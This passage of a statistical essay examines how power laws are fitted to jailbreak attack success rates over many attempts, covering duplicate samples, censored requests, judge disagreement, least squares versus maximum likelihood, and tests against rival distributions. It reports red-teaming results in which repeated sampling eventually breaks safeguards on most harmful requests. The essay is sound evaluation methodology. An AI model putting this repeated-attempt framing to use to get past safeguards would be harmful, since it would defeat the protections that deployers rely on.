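The formula (1−p)^N assumes N independent attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how its own experiment broke this assumption. One attack sent the identical prompt every time to a model running with a fixed random seed at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the likeliest next word. The 100 outputs per request differed only because of small numerical variations in how the computer grouped its work, so they amounted to one attempt copied 100 times. Reading the outputs would not have exposed the fault, because each was a genuine response from the model. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the whole experiment.

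They recommend counting the distinct responses among the N attempts at each request, then dividing the median count by N. In their main runs, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. They treat a low ratio as a warning rather than proof of an error, because a defence that blocks a request may return the same standard refusal each time.

The effect of duplicate attempts depends on how they arise. If all N attempts are exact copies, ASR@N equals ASR@1 and the curve is flat. If every attempt appears twice, the curve shifts sideways but keeps its exponent. If an attack has a pool of only 1,000 prompt variants and the model's response to each is fixed, the curve levels off once every variant has been tried. In the Beta example, this happens at a success rate of 89.4%. Repeats start well before then, since 1,000 random draws from such a pool contain only about 632 different variants. If the number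 of distinct attempts grows as N^0.8, a true exponent of 0.4 becomes 0.32, and the plot is still a straight line.

Attempts can pass the test without being independent, because two refusals that differ by one word count as distinct. Zhang and colleagues found equally many distinct prompts among paraphrased requests and randomly misspelt ones. Yet the paraphrases got past one safety classifier on 26 fewer requests than the misspellings did, and past another on 33 more. Variation among attempts matters only if it affects the outcome.

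In the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B answered 96 of 100 requests harmfully at least once in 100 attempts per request at temperature 1, and 83 at temperature 0. With a defence that asks the model to assess the request before answering, the number fell from 59 to 16. Duplicates may not explain the whole drop in either case, since temperature also changes how the model behaves.

### Requests that never succeed

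A request with no success in n attempts is a censored observation, because the data put an upper limit on its success probability p but don't give a value. An analyst who works with log p cannot use a measured rate of zero, and the easiest solution is to drop the request. Dropping such requests cuts off the left tail of the distribution of p, just as screening out requests after a pilot does.

Biroli's estimates show how much dropping requests with few successes can matter. They measure each request's barrier, the negative natural logarithm of its single-attempt success rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,280 attempts on each of 100 requests, a fit to all the requests gave an average barrier of 2.75. Fitting each request separately gave 2.05, but 20 requests had to be dropped, mostly because they had fewer than three successes. These averages correspond to typical success rates of 6.4% and 12.9%,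 so the model looked twice as easy to break. The change of method by itself seems to matter little, since the two methods gave 3.07 and 3.08 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where Biroli did not have to drop any requests.

A likelihood fit can include a censored request without guessing its p. The request contributes the average of (1−p)^n over the fitted distribution, which is the failure rate the distribution predicts after n attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly count the requests whose success rate is too small to measure with n samples, then choose the distribution so that its share below 1/n matches that count. The data then determine how many requests lie below 1/n, but the shape of the distribution there still comes from the formula the analyst chose.

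A lenient judge can hide censoring. In Biroli's run of 10,000 attempts per request on the Qwen model, Granite flagged every request at least 90 times, so none looked censored. But 39 of the 400 requests had no output that both judges flagged. On a second set of 200 requests, with 1,950 attempts each, the HarmBench classifier flagged nothing for 86, and 135 had no output that both judges flagged. Dropping those 135 would discard about two thirds of the test set.

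### What counts as an attempt and as a success

Even with an accurate judge and complete records, ASR may measure different things in two papers. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. For the first attack, a request counted as broken if any of 392 outputs succeeded, while the second attack was allowed only one output per request. If each output has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so the comparison could not show which attack was better.

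They then ran their own experiment on Llama 2, sampling 49 outputs per request under each of many settings. The single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others. Two settings with the same single-attempt ASR can therefore have quite different curves.

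In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Most of the elaborate attacks in an earlier benchmark had scored below 60% on that model with a similar number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues assume a perfect judge in this part of their argument, but models produce more incoherent text at high temperatures, so false positives may account for some of the 83%.

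Some requests may not be harmful. For example, the same 160 included one for tips on using adult dating apps. A request that the model is right to answer succeeds almost at once, so it lowers the failure curve by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent at large N.

An "attempt" can be one output, one altered version of the prompt, or a search that generates many outputs of its own. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* includes a method that produced up to 25 outputs per request and submitted five for scoring. Counting outputs in fixed groups of five would only shift the curve sideways. But when each new prompt builds on the previous failure, a request has no fixed success probability p, and the exponent no longer describes how difficulty varies between requests.

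Definitions of success vary just as widely. Hughes and colleagues counted any relevant information as a success, even if it was incomplete. Zhang and colleagues reported a second, stricter count beside their main one. For one combination of attack and defence, 67 of 100 requests succeeded by the main count, but only 24 produced specific, usable instructions. When they had two judges score the same 310,000 responses, the judges agreed 87.6% of the time, but the median kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41.

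These choices also change the exponent. On identical outputs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli found a local exponent of 0.33 at 30 attempts with Granite as the judge and 0.13 with the HarmBench classifier. At 3,000 attempts, the values were 0.89 and 0.65. The exponent rose under both judges, so Granite's errors alone do not explain the rise. But the two judges' exponents differed by 0.20 to 0.26 at every number of attempts Biroli reports. That gap is about as wide as the full range of exponents Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to different companies' models, which ran from 0.26 to 0.49.

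## What goes wrong when a straight line is fitted on logarithmic axes

Researchers usually fit a power law by least-squares regression, which finds the line on a log-log plot that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. They often quote R², the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for. The usual standard error for the slope is valid only if the points scatter independently around the line, with normally distributed errors of equal variance. Histograms of rare events and curves of success against attempts do not meet these conditions.

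### Least squares and maximum likelihood for distributions

Clauset and colleagues tried the procedure on artificial data. They drew 10,000 numbers from a power law with a density exponent γ of 2.5 and a minimum of 1, once as continuous values and once as whole numbers, and estimated the exponent in several ways. The ± figures are the standard errors each method gives.

| Method | Continuous values | Whole numbers |
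|---|---|---|
| Least squares, histogram with equal bins | 1.39 ± 0.05 | 1.5 ± 0.1 |
| Least squares, histogram with widening bins | 1.19 ± 0.02 | 1.5 ± 0.1 |
| Least squares, cumulative distribution, binned | 2.480 ± 0.004 | 2.37 ± 0.02 |
| Least squares, cumulative distribution, unbinned | 2.4869 ± 0.0003 | 2.570 ± 0.006 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 ± 0.02 | 2.49 ± 0.02 |

The histogram fits fail because of the nearly empty bins in the tail. In the whole-number data, about 7,450 of the 10,000 values equal 1, but the expected count at 100 is 0.07. The bin at 100 is therefore usually empty, and it drops out of the fit because zero has no logarithm. If the bin contains a value, its count is more than 13 times the expected one. Regression gives that point as much weight as the point at 1, which represents about 7,450 values, so these high points in the tail flatten the fitted line.

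In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen ran a similar test on 50 data sets of 10,000 whole numbers, again with a true exponent of 2.5. Regression on the full histogram gave an average estimate of 1.59, and widening the bins raised this only to 1.78. Regression on just the first five points gave the correct average, because those points hold 96% of the data, but its estimates varied 2.6 times as much between data sets as those from maximum likelihood.

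Maximum likelihood estimation uses the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For continuous values, this gives the earlier estimate, γ̂ = 1 + n/Σ ln(x_i/x_min), whose standard error is approximately (γ̂ − 1)/√n. Because ln(x/x_min) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/(γ − 1), the exponent can be estimated as one plus the reciprocal of the average logarithm. The method counts every observation once and requires no binning.

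With 10,000 observations the standard error is 0.015, and in large samples no unbiased method can achieve a smaller one. The unbinned cumulative fit gave a standard error of 0.0003, fifty times smaller. Its estimate was close to the true value but differed from it by 44 times that standard error. The standard error is too small because the regression formula treats neighbouring points on the cumulative curve as independent, when they share almost all their data.

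This result matters for jailbreak curves because the failure rate is itself the cumulative distribution of the waiting time until the first success. Fitting a straight line to it resembles the cumulative fits in the table, which gave roughly correct slopes but much too small error bars. Since b = γ − 1, the maximum-likelihood standard error for b is about b/√n. For 159 requests and b = 0.31, that is 0.025, even if every request eventually succeeds and the power law holds exactly.

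Maximum likelihood can also give a badly wrong estimate if the formula doesn't suit the type of data. When Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous formula to the whole numbers, they estimated the exponent as 4.46. Three quarters of those values were exactly 1, and they added nothing to the formula's sum because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Numbers of attempts are also whole numbers, so they need the discrete formula. Even with the right formula, we need a separate test to check whether the data follow a power law.

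### Why a high R² is weak evidence

Shalizi points out in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* that any smooth curve looks straight over a small enough region, and that for some distributions this region spans several orders of magnitude. He generated 10,000 numbers from a log-normal distribution and fitted a line to the 5,112 that were at least 1. These covered more than four orders of magnitude, and R² was 0.962, although the data did not come from a power law. In real data on the number of links to political blogs, the log-log plot was visibly curved, but R² was still 0.898.

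R² compares the scatter around the line with the total spread of the points. A quantity that falls steadily over several orders of magnitude has a large total spread, so R² can be high even when the points bend systematically away from the line. A low R² would count against a power law, as Clauset and colleagues note, but it seldom occurs, whatever the true distribution is.

The same happens with curves. In the earlier Beta example (α = 0.4, β = 4), the exponent of the failure rate is twice as large over the third tenfold increase in attempts as over the first, yet a straight line fitted to the values at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts has an R² of 0.98. Its slope gives b = 0.31 instead of the limiting value of 0.40. Extended to a million attempts, the line predicts that 1.3% of requests are still unbroken, twice the true share.

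Another reason success curves tend to have a high R² is that ASR@N can never fall as N grows. Averaging over the same set of attempts also makes the curve smooth, so there is little scatter to lower R², even if the researcher tested only a few requests.

Comparing R² between two formulas is only a little more informative. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) fitted an entropy measure for text sequences against sequence length. For one novel, a power law gave R² values of 0.90 to 0.96 but deviated visibly from the data, while a formula based on a power of the logarithm gave values above 0.97. A reader shown only the power law and an R² of 0.96 would have had little reason to look for another formula.

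### Two different claims about success rates

Hughes and colleagues fit a power law to −log ASR by regressing log(−log ASR) on log N. The failure rate, F = 1 − ASR, is smaller than −log ASR by F²/2 + F³/3 + ⋯, so the two are close only when F is small, and if one follows a power law, the other does not.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 100 attempts, the ASR was 41%, so the failure rate F was 0.59 and −log ASR was 0.89. Their slopes also differ. The local exponent of −log ASR is the local exponent of F multiplied by F/[(1 − F)·(−log(1 − F))], a factor given in the last column.

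| ASR | −log ASR | Failure rate | Ratio of local exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 | 3.9 |
| 41% | 0.89 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| 78% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 0.051 | 0.050 | 1.03 |

If −log ASR (attack success rate) follows an exact power law with b = 0.31, the local exponent of the failure rate (1 − ASR) is 0.19 when the ASR is 41% and 0.27 when it is 78%. A researcher who plots the failure rate on logarithmic axes would therefore see a bend in the same data. The choice of metric also changes forecasts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. A power law for −log ASR drawn through these two results predicts that attacks will still fail on 1.9% of requests after 100 million attempts, while a power law for the failure rate predicts 3.1%.

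The theory does not settle whether to use −log of the success rate or the failure rate. The theorems of Schaeffer and colleagues concern the limit of many attempts, where the two quantities coincide. Their argument that −log of the success rate falls exponentially for a single prompt also replaces it with the failure rate, which is accurate only after many attempts. For a prompt with a 1% chance of success, −log of the success rate is 4.6 at the first attempt and the failure rate is 0.99.

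In the Beta example, −log ASR is much the straighter of the two, but other distributions of difficulty need not behave this way.

### Regression on repeated attempts

Kazdan and colleagues criticise using regression to predict pass@k, and cite Brown and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues as users of it. But they criticise a third formula, which regresses −log(pass@k) on log k. This takes only one logarithm of pass@k, which makes pass@k itself a power law. Because pass@k rises with k, the fitted curve eventually exceeds 100%.

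In the Beta example, the success rate is 40.7% after 10 attempts and 73.6% after 100. Fitted to these two points, the formula of Kazdan and colleagues gives a success rate of 133% at 1,000 attempts, while the formula of Hughes and colleagues gives 90.1%. The true value is 89.4%.

Kazdan and colleagues report that regression often predicted impossible rates above 1, which they capped at 1 before computing the errors. The Best-of-N formula cannot produce such rates, since exp(−a·N^(−b)) is always below 1. Their experiments are therefore good evidence against the formula they tested, but don't show how the Best-of-N fit would have performed on the same data.

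Brown and colleagues fitted exp(a·k^b), with negative a and b, directly to the success rate at 40 logarithmically spaced values of k, so they did not use the single-logarithm regression either. This is the same curve as in Hughes and colleagues, but the fit weights errors differently. In a fit to the success rate itself, predicting 97% instead of 95% counts as much as predicting 43% instead of 41%. After two logarithms are taken, the error at 95% is more than nine times as large as the error at 41% and contributes about 90 times as much to the sum of squares. If the true curve bends, the two methods will give different exponents.

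Kazdan and colleagues' statistical objections apply to all these formulas. One is that estimates at different k are not independent. They prove that, for a single problem with some successes and some failures, the estimate of pass@k at one k determines the estimates at all the others, because each depends only on the number of successes. The whole curve for 159 requests is therefore computed from at most 159 success counts, however many points the researcher plots. Plotting 400 points instead of 40 would shrink the reported standard error by a factor of about three, even though no new attempts were made.

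Estimates at different k also have different variances. For a problem with a 1% chance of success and 100 recorded attempts, their formulas give a standard error of 0.01 for pass@1 and 0.48 for pass@100. Averaging over problems and taking logarithms changes the standard errors but does not make them equal. If a researcher draws 159 requests at random from the Beta example and makes 10,000 attempts on each, the standard error of log(−log ASR) is about 0.045 at one attempt and 0.39 at 10,000, where the value depends on only the handful of requests that remain unbroken.

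The textbook remedy is to weight each point by the inverse of its variance, which would give the first point about 70 times the weight of the last. But this can make a forecast worse, because the most precise points are at small N, where a power law is least likely to hold. Kazdan and colleagues also object that the power law may hold only at large k or not at all. They avoid the regression by fitting a beta-binomial model to the success counts of individual problems.

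### Early points, zeros and floors

Hughes and colleagues leave out the first five points when they fit their curves. This can be reasonable, since a power law may emerge only once faster-changing terms have become negligible. Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar argument to justify leaving the smallest models out of fits of training loss against compute. But the choice of cut-off affects the exponent. In the Beta example, fitting the failure rate up to 1,000 attempts gives b = 0.31 if the fit starts at one attempt, 0.37 if it starts at 10 and 0.39 if it starts at 100. The number of attempts that five points cover depends on the grid spacing, so dropping a fixed number of points doesn't correspond to any particular cut-off.

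For distributions, Clauset and colleagues choose the cut-off x_min that minimises the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data above it and that of the fitted power law. In their simulations, a cut-off slightly too low quickly biased the exponent, while one too high mainly wasted data. A success curve has the same trade-off, and its late points are also the noisiest, so the advice from histograms, where Goldstein and colleagues obtained the right exponent by keeping only the first five points, does not transfer.

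Zeros are also a problem because they have no logarithm. The Pythia models, for example, scored zero on competitive programming problems, which leaves no curve to fit on a logarithmic axis. Hughes and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of a plot of repeated, unaltered requests where its attack success rate (ASR) was 0%. An ASR of 100% causes the same problem when −log ASR is plotted on a logarithmic axis, because −log ASR is then zero.

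Leaving out zeros biases the measured ASR upwards. If the true ASR at one attempt is 0.2%, a test of 159 requests has a 73% chance of recording no successes. Among tests with at least one success, the average ASR is 0.73%, nearly four times the true value. Replacing zeros with a small number keeps the points, but the fit then depends on the number chosen. A likelihood fit to the counts needs neither adjustment.

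A constant floor bends the curve, and the bend is easy to miss. Suppose −log ASR is N^(−0.4) + 0.05, perhaps because some requests never succeed or because human reviewers reclassified some successes after sampling had stopped. A line fitted at 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts has a slope of 0.30 instead of 0.40, and an R² of 0.996. At a million attempts, it predicts that 1.4% of requests will be unbroken, when the true share is 5.3%. Ignoring the floor makes the exponent too low but the forecast of eventual success too high. Adding the constant to the formula helps only if the data extend far enough to show the curve flattening.

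### When regression is adequate

Regression works well when the points are dense, independent and precisely measured, and when the researcher wants values only within the measured range. A researcher can make the attempts independent by generating a fresh batch for each N. If N doubles each time, all the batches together contain only about twice as many attempts as the largest one. The points still share the same requests, so the uncertainty from choosing those requests remains. Precision also requires many requests. With 159 requests, an ASR near 50% measured from a single batch has a standard error of about four percentage points.

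Making many attempts reduces some of the other problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues used all the recorded attempts, often 10,000 per prompt, least squares gave exponents close to those from fitting the distribution of success chances, though the agreement was better for mathematics problems than for jailbreaks. On artificial data with fewer prompts and attempts, the relative error of least squares was about ten times that of fitting the distribution. Kazdan and colleagues, who used dozens to hundreds of samples for their predictions, accept that power-law fits might be more viable for laboratories that can generate far more.

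Whether the power law is true hardly matters for interpolation. In the Beta example, a straight line between the failure rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts gives the rate at 316 attempts to within a tenth of a percentage point. But the same line gives a failure rate of more than 160% when extended back to a single attempt.

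## Testing a power law against its rivals

Every fitting method returns an exponent, whether or not the data follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues therefore combined the fit with one test that can reject the power law outright and another that compares it with rival distributions. Their method has become the usual way to examine claims about power-law distributions. It requires independent observations of one quantity, so researchers who study success curves have to adapt it.

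### The recipe for distributions

The analyst first chooses the cut-off, x_min, that minimises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D between the data above it and their best-fitting power law. D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The density exponent γ is the maximum-likelihood estimate from the data above x_min.

In a deliberately difficult simulation, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations above the cut-off to locate it well. According to the review *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), later theoretical work found that their method tends to set the cut-off too high and gives a larger error in the exponent than the best possible cut-off would.

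The goodness-of-fit test estimates how often a true power law would produce a gap D as large as the one in the data. The analyst generates a few thousand artificial data sets of the same size as the real one. If n_tail of the n real observations lie above the cut-off, each artificial observation is drawn from the fitted power law with probability n_tail/n. Otherwise it is drawn at random from the real observations below the cut-off. The analyst repeats the whole fit on each artificial data set and records its D. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger D than the real one. Without the refitting, the artificial gaps would be too large, which would inflate the p-value, and the test would reject the power law too rarely.

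Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. Researchers usually hope for a small p-value, because it rejects a hypothesis they want to replace. Here the power law passes only if p is large enough, so 0.1 is a stricter threshold than the customary 0.05. At this threshold, the test also rejects a true power law about one time in ten.

### The rival distributions

A power law that passes a goodness-of-fit test may still fit worse than another distribution. The table lists the main rivals. The last column gives the steepness of the density on log-log axes, which is constant only for a power law.

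| Distribution | Density above the cut-off, up to a constant | Steepness at x |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | x^(−γ) | γ |
| Exponential | e^(−λx) | λx |
| Stretched exponential | x^(c−1)·e^(−λx^c) | 1 − c + cλx^c |
| Log-normal | (1/x)·exp[−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)] | 1 + (ln x − μ)/σ² |
| Power law with cut-off | x^(−γ)·e^(−λx) | γ + λx |

On log-log axes, an exponential steepens in proportion to x, so its tail is thin. A stretched exponential with c below 1 has a heavier tail, but it still eventually falls faster than any power law. A power law with an exponential cut-off looks straight until x approaches 1/λ and then drops away, so the most extreme events are very rare.

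The log-normal is the hardest rival to tell from a power law, because its steepness on a log-log plot grows only with the logarithm of x. Clauset and colleagues tested their methods on a log-normal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2. Its steepness rises from 1.6 at x = 15 to 2.8 at x = 1,500. Scatter in a small sample can easily hide that bend.

To compare a power law with a rival, the analyst fits both to the n observations above the cut-off and computes the log-likelihood ratio R. For each observation, the analyst subtracts the log-density under the rival from the log-density under the power law, and R is the sum of these differences. A positive R favours the power law, and a negative R favours the rival. Because R varies by chance, Vuong's method divides it by √n times the standard deviation of the differences and converts the result into a p-value for the sign of R. If the p-value is 0.1 or more,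 the test is inconclusive. For the populations of US cities, the normalised ratio against the log-normal was −0.09, with a p-value of 0.93, so the data hardly distinguish the two.

Treating the comparison as undecided unless R is statistically significant greatly reduces mistakes. In simulations with power-law and log-normal data, judging by the sign of R alone often picked the wrong distribution at moderate sample sizes. Counting only significant results cut the errors to a few per thousand. The power law with cut-off needs a modified test because it becomes a pure power law when λ = 0, so it can never fit worse than the pure power law.

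### What a pass means

Clauset and colleagues applied the recipe to 24 data sets that people had described as power laws, including city populations, earthquakes, wars and links between websites. The goodness-of-fit test rejected a power law for seven of them. After comparing the power law with rival distributions, they rated the support for a pure power law "good" in one case, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, and "moderate" in ten. In ten more they accepted a power law only with a cut-off, and in three they found no support.

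A power law can pass a goodness-of-fit test even when another distribution fits the data clearly better. The intensities of solar flares had a goodness-of-fit p-value of 1.00, the highest possible, yet the likelihood ratio strongly favoured a power law with a cut-off. Telephone calls passed with p = 0.63, but both the log-normal and the power law with a cut-off fitted significantly better. The likelihood ratio ruled out the log-normal in only one data set, the sizes of files sent over the web, where the power law had itself failed the goodness-of-fit test. Even for the word frequencies, the ratio favoured the power law over the log-normal, but not significantly (p = 0.69).

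Passing also depends heavily on the amount of data. Nine of the 24 data sets had fewer than 300 observations above the cut-off, and all nine passed. Seven of the 15 larger ones failed. In simulations with 100 or fewer observations, the average p-value was above 0.1 whether the data came from a power law, a log-normal or an exponential distribution.

Chance gaps between the data and the fitted power law shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. If the analyst fixes the cut-off in advance, the test rejects a power law only when the largest gap, D, exceeds about 0.96/√n, which is about 10 percentage points for 100 observations and 1 point for 10,000.

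This limits the recipe's use for jailbreaks, where it could be applied to the waiting times until each request's first success. In the earlier Beta example, 159 requests with a lower cut-off of 100 attempts would leave about 42 waiting times, and the test would also have to account for the few censored at 10,000 attempts. With 42 observations, the fitted curve could be wrong by almost 15 percentage points and still pass the test.

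### The demand for a mechanism

Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argued in *Science* in 2012 that a useful power law needs both statistical support and a mechanism that explains it. Johnston reported in *Pondering the power law* that they thought many published power laws were weak on both counts. Their example of a good power law was the relation between an organism's size and its metabolic rate, which has a theory to explain it and holds from bacteria to whales.

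They also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a power law should look straight over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. Jailbreak curves fall well short of this on the vertical axis. With b = 0.31, going from one attempt to 10,000 reduces −log ASR by a factor of only 17. Reducing it by a factor of 100 would take nearly three million attempts.

Stumpf and Porter, citing Clauset and colleagues, wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of reported power laws had failed statistical testing. The blog post *Rah Power Laws* disputed this, pointing out that 17 of the 24 data sets in the cited study had passed. *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012), by a co-author of the recipe, replied that only one of the 24 had strong support once rivals were considered.

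The two counts are useful for different purposes. A power law that passes may be good enough for summarising the data. *Cozy Catastrophes* was concerned with forecasts that extend power laws to disasters far larger than any on record. Those forecasts depend on the exact shape of the tail. For fires, solar flares and earthquakes, the evidence favoured a cut-off, which makes such disasters much less likely. Forecasts from jailbreak curves likewise depend on a part of the curve beyond the data.

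When statistical tests are inconclusive, a mechanism can help, and Clauset and colleagues recommend looking for one. Schaeffer and colleagues' theory provides a partial mechanism for jailbreak curves, but it does not explain why the success chances should have the distribution near zero that a power law needs. For example, if a request's success chance were the product of many independent factors, it would be roughly log-normal, which does not lead to a power law.

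### The dispute over scale-free networks

The longest argument about the recipe concerns networks. A network is called scale-free if the degrees of its nodes (the number of links each has) follow a power law. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) applied the recipe to 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. The log-normal fitted significantly better than the power law in 48% of them and significantly worse in 12%. Even the exponential, which has a thin tail, fitted better than the power law in 41% and worse in 33%.

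Many of the data sets contain several networks, such as snapshots from different dates, so Broido and Clauset graded each data set by how many of its networks met their conditions. In 29% of data sets, the power law passed the goodness-of-fit test for at least half of the networks. Only 4% met the strictest standard, which required a pass for at least 90% of the networks, at least 50 nodes above the cut-off, an exponent between 2 and 3, and no better-fitting rival for at least 95% of the networks. Another 49% showed no evidence of a power law, even by the weakest standard.

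The required range of exponents strongly affects these figures. In an earlier version of the study, Broido and Clauset (2018) placed about 11% of data sets in their second-highest category. This rose to 23% when they dropped the limits on the exponent and stopped counting the power law with cut-off as a rival, and nearly all of the increase came from dropping the limits. Whether a distribution is a power law doesn't depend on its exponent falling between 2 and 3, the range theorists often single out. Waiting times for a jailbreak with b = 0.31 have a density exponent of 1.31, so they would fail the exponent requirement even if they followed a power law perfectly.

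Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, argue that real processes are too noisy to produce a pure power law. They use a broader class of distributions, in which the probability that a node's degree exceeds k is ℓ(k)·k^(−(γ−1)). The factor ℓ(k) can be any slowly varying function, such as a constant or a logarithm, meaning that ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) approaches 1 for any fixed t as k grows.

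Voitalov and colleagues counted a network as a power law if three estimators of γ all gave a value below 5, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. In a collection of 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes, 49% of the undirected ones qualified. This does not contradict Broido and Clauset's figure of 4%, because the two studies used different definitions and different networks.

The broader definition describes only the limit of very large values, so no finite data set can test it. Voitalov and colleagues point out that some distributions in the class look nothing like power laws at any given sample size, while some outside it look just like them. Forecasts would have the same problem. If an attack's failure rate with N attempts were proportional to ln(N)·N^(−0.4), it would belong to this class with a limiting exponent of 0.40, but its local exponent would be 0.18 at 100 attempts, 0.29 at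 10,000 and 0.35 at 100 million. Knowing that the curve is a power law in the limit would not justify extending a straight line on a log-log plot from the first 10,000 attempts.

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, argues that clearer terminology would remove much of the controversy. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, similarly attributes such disputes across many fields mainly to differences in methods and interpretation, and much less to new findings. He also notes that in very large data sets, almost any deviation from a law is statistically significant. A test can therefore reject a law over a deviation too small to matter in practice, or fail to reject one because there is too little data.

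### When observations depend on each other

The recipe assumes that the observations are independent. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) simulated data sets of 100,000 values that followed a power law exactly in the long run, but in which each value depended on the one before. At the threshold they used, the test should have rejected 5% of these data sets, but it rejected nearly all of them. Dependent observations carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so they scatter more widely around the true law than the test allows for.

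To correct for this, Gerlach and Altmann estimate how far apart two observations must be to be effectively independent, then test a random subsample of the corresponding size. In the simulation this distance was 407 steps, so the 100,000 values were equivalent to about 245 independent ones. Testing subsamples of up to that size brought the rejection rate back to 5%. They also tested four real data sets, which covered earthquakes, the spacing of a word in a novel, word frequencies and internet links. The standard test rejected the proposed law in all four, but the corrected test did not reject it in three of them.

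The correction prevents false rejections, but it leaves so little data that even a wrong law may pass the test. It reduces the 59,555 earthquakes to about 75 independent observations, fewer than the 100 with which Clauset and colleagues could not distinguish even exponential data from a power law. Gerlach and Altmann say that failing to reject a law does not confirm it.

### Comparing models of a curve

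Most fits to safety metrics are curves through data points that are averages, each with an error. To compute a likelihood, the researcher first has to model those errors as well as the curve.

Information criteria offer a simple way to compare models. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood at the best fit. Lower values are better, and only differences between models matter. When there are few data points, a corrected version, AICc, adds 2k(k+1)/(n−k−1) for n points. With eight points, going from two parameters to three adds 5.6 to the score, so the third parameter must raise ln L by more than 2.8 to be worth including. Broido and Clauset obtained similar results for networks with information criteria and with likelihood ratios. But an information criterion always ranks one model first and includes no significance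 test to show when the data can't distinguish between the models.

A parabola, log y = c₀ + c₁·log N + c₂·(log N)², is a useful rival to a power law for any log-log curve. A power law requires c₂ = 0, so a c₂ clearly different from zero shows that the local exponent changes with N. The table shows a straight line and a parabola fitted to the failure rates in the Beta example at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

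| Attempts N | True failure rate | Straight line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.67% | 1.3% | 0.14% |

The parabola correctly shows that the curve steepens, but it keeps steepening at the same rate. In the example, the curve's local exponent settles at 0.40, while the parabola's reaches 0.78 at a million attempts. The parabola's forecast there is too low by a factor of about five, a larger error than the straight line's. A log-quadratic fit is therefore useful for detecting a bend but forecasts poorly. If the curve bends the other way, the parabola eventually turns upwards, implying that extra attempts make an attack less successful.

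Researchers can also compare models by how well they predict points left out of the fit. Leaving out one point in the middle mostly tests interpolation, which many wrong formulas do well. Leaving out the points at the far end is a better test of how well a model forecasts.

Neighbouring points on a success curve overlap, which weakens both methods. The points on either side of a left-out point nearly determine it, and an information criterion that treats the points as independent overstates the evidence. Plotting ten times as many points from the same data would make the difference in log-likelihood about ten times as large.

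One solution is to compare the models on the success counts of individual requests. Suppose the success chances follow a Beta distribution in one model and a log-normal distribution in another. Each model gives a probability for the number of successes on each request, so the researcher can add up the differences in log-probability over the requests and apply Vuong's test. The sample size is then the number of requests, however many points the curve has. The test can again favor neither model, which is likely when there are only 159 requests and the models differ mainly on the hardest few.

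### Two tests of training curves

Two papers from 2026 show how much the choice of rivals matters. Both study how a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as training grows. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small models on ordinary text and on random walks, which are sequences made by moving at random between linked points in a network. They fitted a power law plus a constant, and warn that omitting the constant can make the exponent less than half its correct value.

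They compared the power law with one rival, an exponential decline towards a constant. For loss against the amount of data, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller. For loss against model size, it was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. Both formulas have three parameters, so neither was more flexible.

The result is good evidence against an exponential, but an exponential is usually easy to rule out. Clauset and colleagues ruled it out in 21 of their 24 data sets, and the log-normal in only one. A curve that bends gradually on log-log axes could fit as well as the power law or better, and a comparison with an exponential would not show this. Barkeshli and colleagues say that such fits are meant to predict loss several orders of magnitude beyond the data, which is where gradual bends matter most.

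Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, set a harder test. They trained small models on transcripts of speech recorded around young children and on artificial dialogues written for a two-year-old. For the main fits they used eight amounts of text, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. Before looking at the results, they wrote down numerical conditions that a power law plus a constant would have to meet:

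- The exponent had to lie between 0.05 and 1.5, with a reasonably narrow interval.
- AICc had to be at least 2 points lower than for a log-linear curve, and no more than 2 points higher than for a log-quadratic one.
- R² had to be at least 0.98, without large errors or long runs of errors in the same direction.
- When they left out each amount of text in turn, the fit to the others had to predict at least seven of the eight losses to within two standard deviations.
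- Three separate random selections of the training text had to give consistent exponents.

None of the main fits met all the conditions. For the smaller model trained on the recorded speech, the log-linear curve had a lower (better) AICc than the power law, 58.5 against 71.9, even though the power law's R² was 0.965, which many papers would present as support. In representative cases, the power-law fit predicted at most two of the eight left-out losses closely enough.

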